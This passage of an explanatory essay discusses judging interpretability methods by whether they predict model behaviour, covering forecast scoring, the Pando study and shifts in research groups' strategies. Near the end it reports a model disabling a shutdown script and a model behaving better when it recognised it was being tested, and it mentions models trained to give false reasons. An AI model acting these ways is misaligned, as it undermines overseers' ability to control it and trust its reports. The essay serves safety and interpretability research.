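None of the four meets all three requirements. These are broad judgements, and the one on attention patterns seems too harsh, since attention patterns helped predict which transformers would learn the nesting rule. But those predictions relied on many other models that researchers had already tested.

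### One neuron, two readings

Lee and colleagues use an example from translation to explain why prediction is needed. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and a model writes "El doctor", the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would mean the neuron only expresses a gender the model already has.

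| Person in the sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | active | active |
| Female doctor | active | inactive |
| Male nurse | inactive | active |

The training data contains male doctors but no female doctors or male nurses, so it fits both readings perfectly. Disabling the neuron on those training sentences would have the same effect under either reading. To tell the readings apart, the researcher needs sentences about female doctors or male nurses. Which reading is correct matters for repair, since disabling a neuron that detects men would not remove a bias and could make the model worse at expressing gender correctly.

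In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall were tied together in the same way, and nobody examining the agent thought of separating them. Lee and colleagues use a thought experiment to suggest how an explanation might prompt that step. If no one had ever considered gender bias in translation, a researcher might still notice that the model's internal features for profession and gender were entangled, and write test sentences that break the association. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher would have to commit to a specific measure of entanglement, and that different underlying causes could produce the same measurement.

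### Prediction without a true causal story

Li and colleagues defend prediction as a worthwhile aim even when an explanation gets the causes wrong. They draw on the long dispute between realists and instrumentalists in the philosophy of science. Realists think that concepts such as quarks and gravity refer to real things. Instrumentalists think the purpose of science is to predict what we will observe, whether or not its concepts describe anything real. On the instrumentalist view, we can describe a transformer as representing nested structure if this helps us predict its answers, even if the attention heads that led us to this description don't carry out the nesting rule.

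They compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. A doctor could use that link without believing that hair colour affects pain. Li and colleagues add that causal experiments can also mislead. Editing a single gene can trigger a cell's defences against tumours, so researchers may unknowingly study cells whose defences are faulty. Disabling one part of a neural network may similarly disturb other parts.

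The proposal aims for something like the tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify where it may stop working. A correlation could be enough to predict where a model may fail, but it would be less useful for fixing the model. *Position* also calls for interpretations that predict which interventions would change a model's behaviour. An attention head that is merely correlated with good behaviour can help a developer choose between two models, but strengthening that head might do nothing or make the model worse.

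### What a full test would involve

The studies of games, X-rays and robots each include some parts of a fair test of forecasting. A full test would combine them:

1. Define harm, then choose a list of environment changes that includes many harmless ones. Hide the list from the people who produce the explanations.
2. Produce the explanations using only the agent and its original environment.
3. Show the list to two groups of forecasters. Both groups get the same description of the task and recordings of the agent, but only one gets the explanation.
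4. Record each forecast as a probability of failure before anyone runs the agent under the changes.
5. Run the agent under every change on the list, and score both groups alongside baseline forecasters such as RoboART.
6. Repeat this with many agents, including some that differ only in their random seed.

Hiding the list stops researchers from choosing, perhaps unconsciously, an explanation that suits the test. Testing forecasts on agents that differ only in their random seed, like the question-forming transformers, shows whether forecasters have learned anything from the agents themselves.

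The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a simple way to score probabilities. If p is the forecast probability of failure, and o is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, then

cost = (p − o)².

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the agent fails and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

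This rule encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance of failure is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. The second term depends on how likely failure is, so a score means little without a baseline. If one change in ten is harmful, someone who forecasts 0.1 every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular change.

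Suppose the warehouse engineer, who has studied an explanation of the robot's policy, and the colleague, who hasn't, give these probabilities of failure:

| Change | Failed? | Engineer | Cost | Colleague | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the floor tape | yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Move the loading dock | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Dim the lights | no | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
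| Add a second robot | yes | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Repaint the shelves | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Use larger boxes | no | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.18 |

The engineer wins narrowly, mostly because of the floor tape. If the robot had still worked without the tape, the engineer's score would have been 0.29 and the colleague would have won easily.

### Two tests that come close

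In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared forecasters with and without explanations across 720 small language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields like price and colour. Each model's hidden rule was a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of those fields.

Each forecaster was a pair of larger language models. GPT-5.1 studied ten of a small model's decisions and guessed the rule behind them, then GPT-4.1 used that guess to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. Some forecasters also received the output of one explanation method for the same ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues had trained a third of the small models to state their true rule when asked for a reason, a third to state a false one, and a third to give no reason. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions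 for each group.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
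| None, but the forecaster is a program that considers only decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models stated their true rule, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the gradient methods improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points, and the other methods gave no reliable benefit. The last row shows a stronger baseline, a program that uses no explanation. It was almost as accurate as relevance patching, with almost no difference between the two on the models that gave false reasons.

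Relevance patching improved the identification of fields much more than the prediction of decisions. For rules with four fields, a combined measure of precision and recall for naming the right fields rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Someone can know that price matters without knowing the price at which the answer changes. The Amidar heatmaps had the same limitation.

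*Pando* has the matched groups, strong baselines and many models that a full test needs, but it does not test a change of environment, because the cases to predict came from the same source as the ten examples.

The competition that Štefánik and colleagues proposed does include changes. Its hidden test uses 30 unpublished mathematics problems and at least eight models, for about 240 cases. The entrants' programs run without internet access. But entrants learn which type of change to expect, and the organizers leave out cases where the effect isn't clear-cut. They score entries by accuracy, so a hesitant forecast counts the same as a confident one.

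### Could forecasters succeed without the explanation?

A black-box predictor, such as RoboART or the network that estimates a CoinRun agent's reward from its weights, could win such a contest without explaining anything. Supporters of the proposal can accept this, because the test measures what the explanation adds. But it follows that predictive power can only measure how useful an explanation is for a particular purpose, not define what an explanation is.

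Forecasters may also succeed by using general knowledge, as the language models did when they predicted a classifier's errors from the names of its categories. Comparing forecasters who have the explanation with forecasters who don't controls for most of this effect. A third group could receive an explanation of a different agent, to test whether any detailed-looking document would help as much. *Pando* avoids the problem by using random rules that nobody could guess from knowing about cars.

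Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the improvement in accuracy that an ideal forecaster could get from an explanation:

improvement ≤ √(I ÷ 2),

where I is the information the explanation carries about the model's answer beyond what the forecaster already has, in units called nats. If I is 0.02, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. A small improvement may therefore mean that the case was easy to predict without the explanation, and the method might do better on a stranger agent.

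### Which changes, and is there an answer to find?

The results depend on which changes are on the list. A method that reveals reliance on colour will look far better if half the changes are recolourings than if none are. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing the changes at random from a large collection such as HackAtari, and by limiting their conclusions to changes of that kind. They could also ask both groups to propose changes and compare how many are harmful. That would be closer to what an engineer needs, but it would require a rule against changes that make the task impossible, such as switching off the cameras.

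Another objection is that the training data may not determine the answer. In CoinRun, for example, the data fit both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. But a trained agent does one or the other when the coin moves, and its behaviour depends on weights that already exist. If an explanation can't reveal which it will do, a forecaster who sees that the data fit both goals equally well can give a probability of 0.5 and receive a penalty of 0.25, while an overconfident forecaster risks a penalty of almost 1. Recognising the tie also shows the developer which test to run.

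The problem that Hase and colleagues identified with masked inputs also affects a common way of scoring explanations, which is to delete the words an explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence falls. They accept that the deletion causes the fall, but object that people take the score to show only what the model learned from its data. Even after they trained models on masked texts, only one of the methods they compared, a search procedure of their own, consistently beat random search on these scores.

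This is a serious problem for deletion scores but a smaller one for forecasts of how an agent will handle real environment changes. If a Pong agent loses when its opponent disappears, it still loses even if its starting weights are the only reason, and a good forecaster should have expected that. The changes must be ones the agent could plausibly meet. Retraining the agent on altered inputs, as Hase and colleagues do with their language models, would not help because it would produce a different agent from the one the developer wants to know about. Other ways of scoring explanations have problems too. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

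### Tuning to the test, and other uses of explanations

People who compete on a standard are tempted to tune their methods to it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The usual defence is to keep testing on new agents and new kinds of change.

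Zhong and colleagues measured how much tuning could improve scores on their own test. They had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 variants of a forecaster, using only the car-buying models to develop them. The best variant beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models, 1.4 points on the other two kinds of decision, and 0.8 points on the models that gave false reasons. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they shrink as one would expect if part of the gain came from tuning.

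Explanations also serve purposes other than forecasting. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging them more broadly, by the decisions they make possible. These include removing bad training data, repairing a model, checking that a company follows the law, and teaching chess grandmasters new ideas found inside a chess program. A person refused a loan may want an explanation that shows what to change before applying again.

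Several of these uses also depend on forecasts. Someone who repairs a model expects the edit to fix one behaviour and leave the others unchanged. Telling a loan applicant to earn more is good advice only if a higher income would change the decision. But a person contesting a refusal may need to know whether the system used their ethnicity in that one decision. Predicting other decisions correctly cannot establish this, so faithfulness still matters separately.

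### Which research groups have changed course?

Recent papers supporting the proposal share some authors, so their support isn't entirely independent. Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and Naomi Saphra co-wrote the latter and the transformer study. Orgad and colleagues also report that the field falls short of their standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

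The clearest change has come at Google DeepMind, where Nanda and colleagues moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now check their progress with "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal, such as testing a falsifiable prediction. They had forecast that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on out-of-distribution data, and they changed course partly because those classifiers mostly didn't. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring mainly how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity, and concluded that these scores had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

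They also recommend trying simple methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Without analysing the network's internal activity, they predicted the effect of stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else. With that change, the model always complied.

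Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic makes more limited use of objective tasks. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The team's work has still been useful in practice. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often recognized that it was being tested. When the team suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

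*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on this pragmatic kind of interpretability. Most of their practical tasks so far, such as finding a hidden goal or steering a model, don't involve forecasting what happens when the environment changes.

Some researchers resist judging their work by practical tasks. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, defends research driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. A commenter on the DeepMind team's article made a similar point by imagining Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical value of their theories before developing them. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but think too much of it already does.

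OpenAI has continued to pursue full understanding. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training models with far fewer internal connections so that people can trace how they work, and calls this "a very ambitious bet". In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) supports such work, speaking personally and not for OpenAI. Gao argues that developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future systems, or at least get a warning before it fails. This is a claim about forecasting, so the disagreement is partly about how soon interpretability research should have to show that it improves forecasts.

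Gao would measure progress by whether researchers can replace a network's features with written explanations, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, without making the network perform worse. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures. A method that scored well would show that its explanations are faithful on the data used for the check. It could still fail to predict behaviour on new data, as it would have for the 18 parentheses models that followed a different rule on the new strings.
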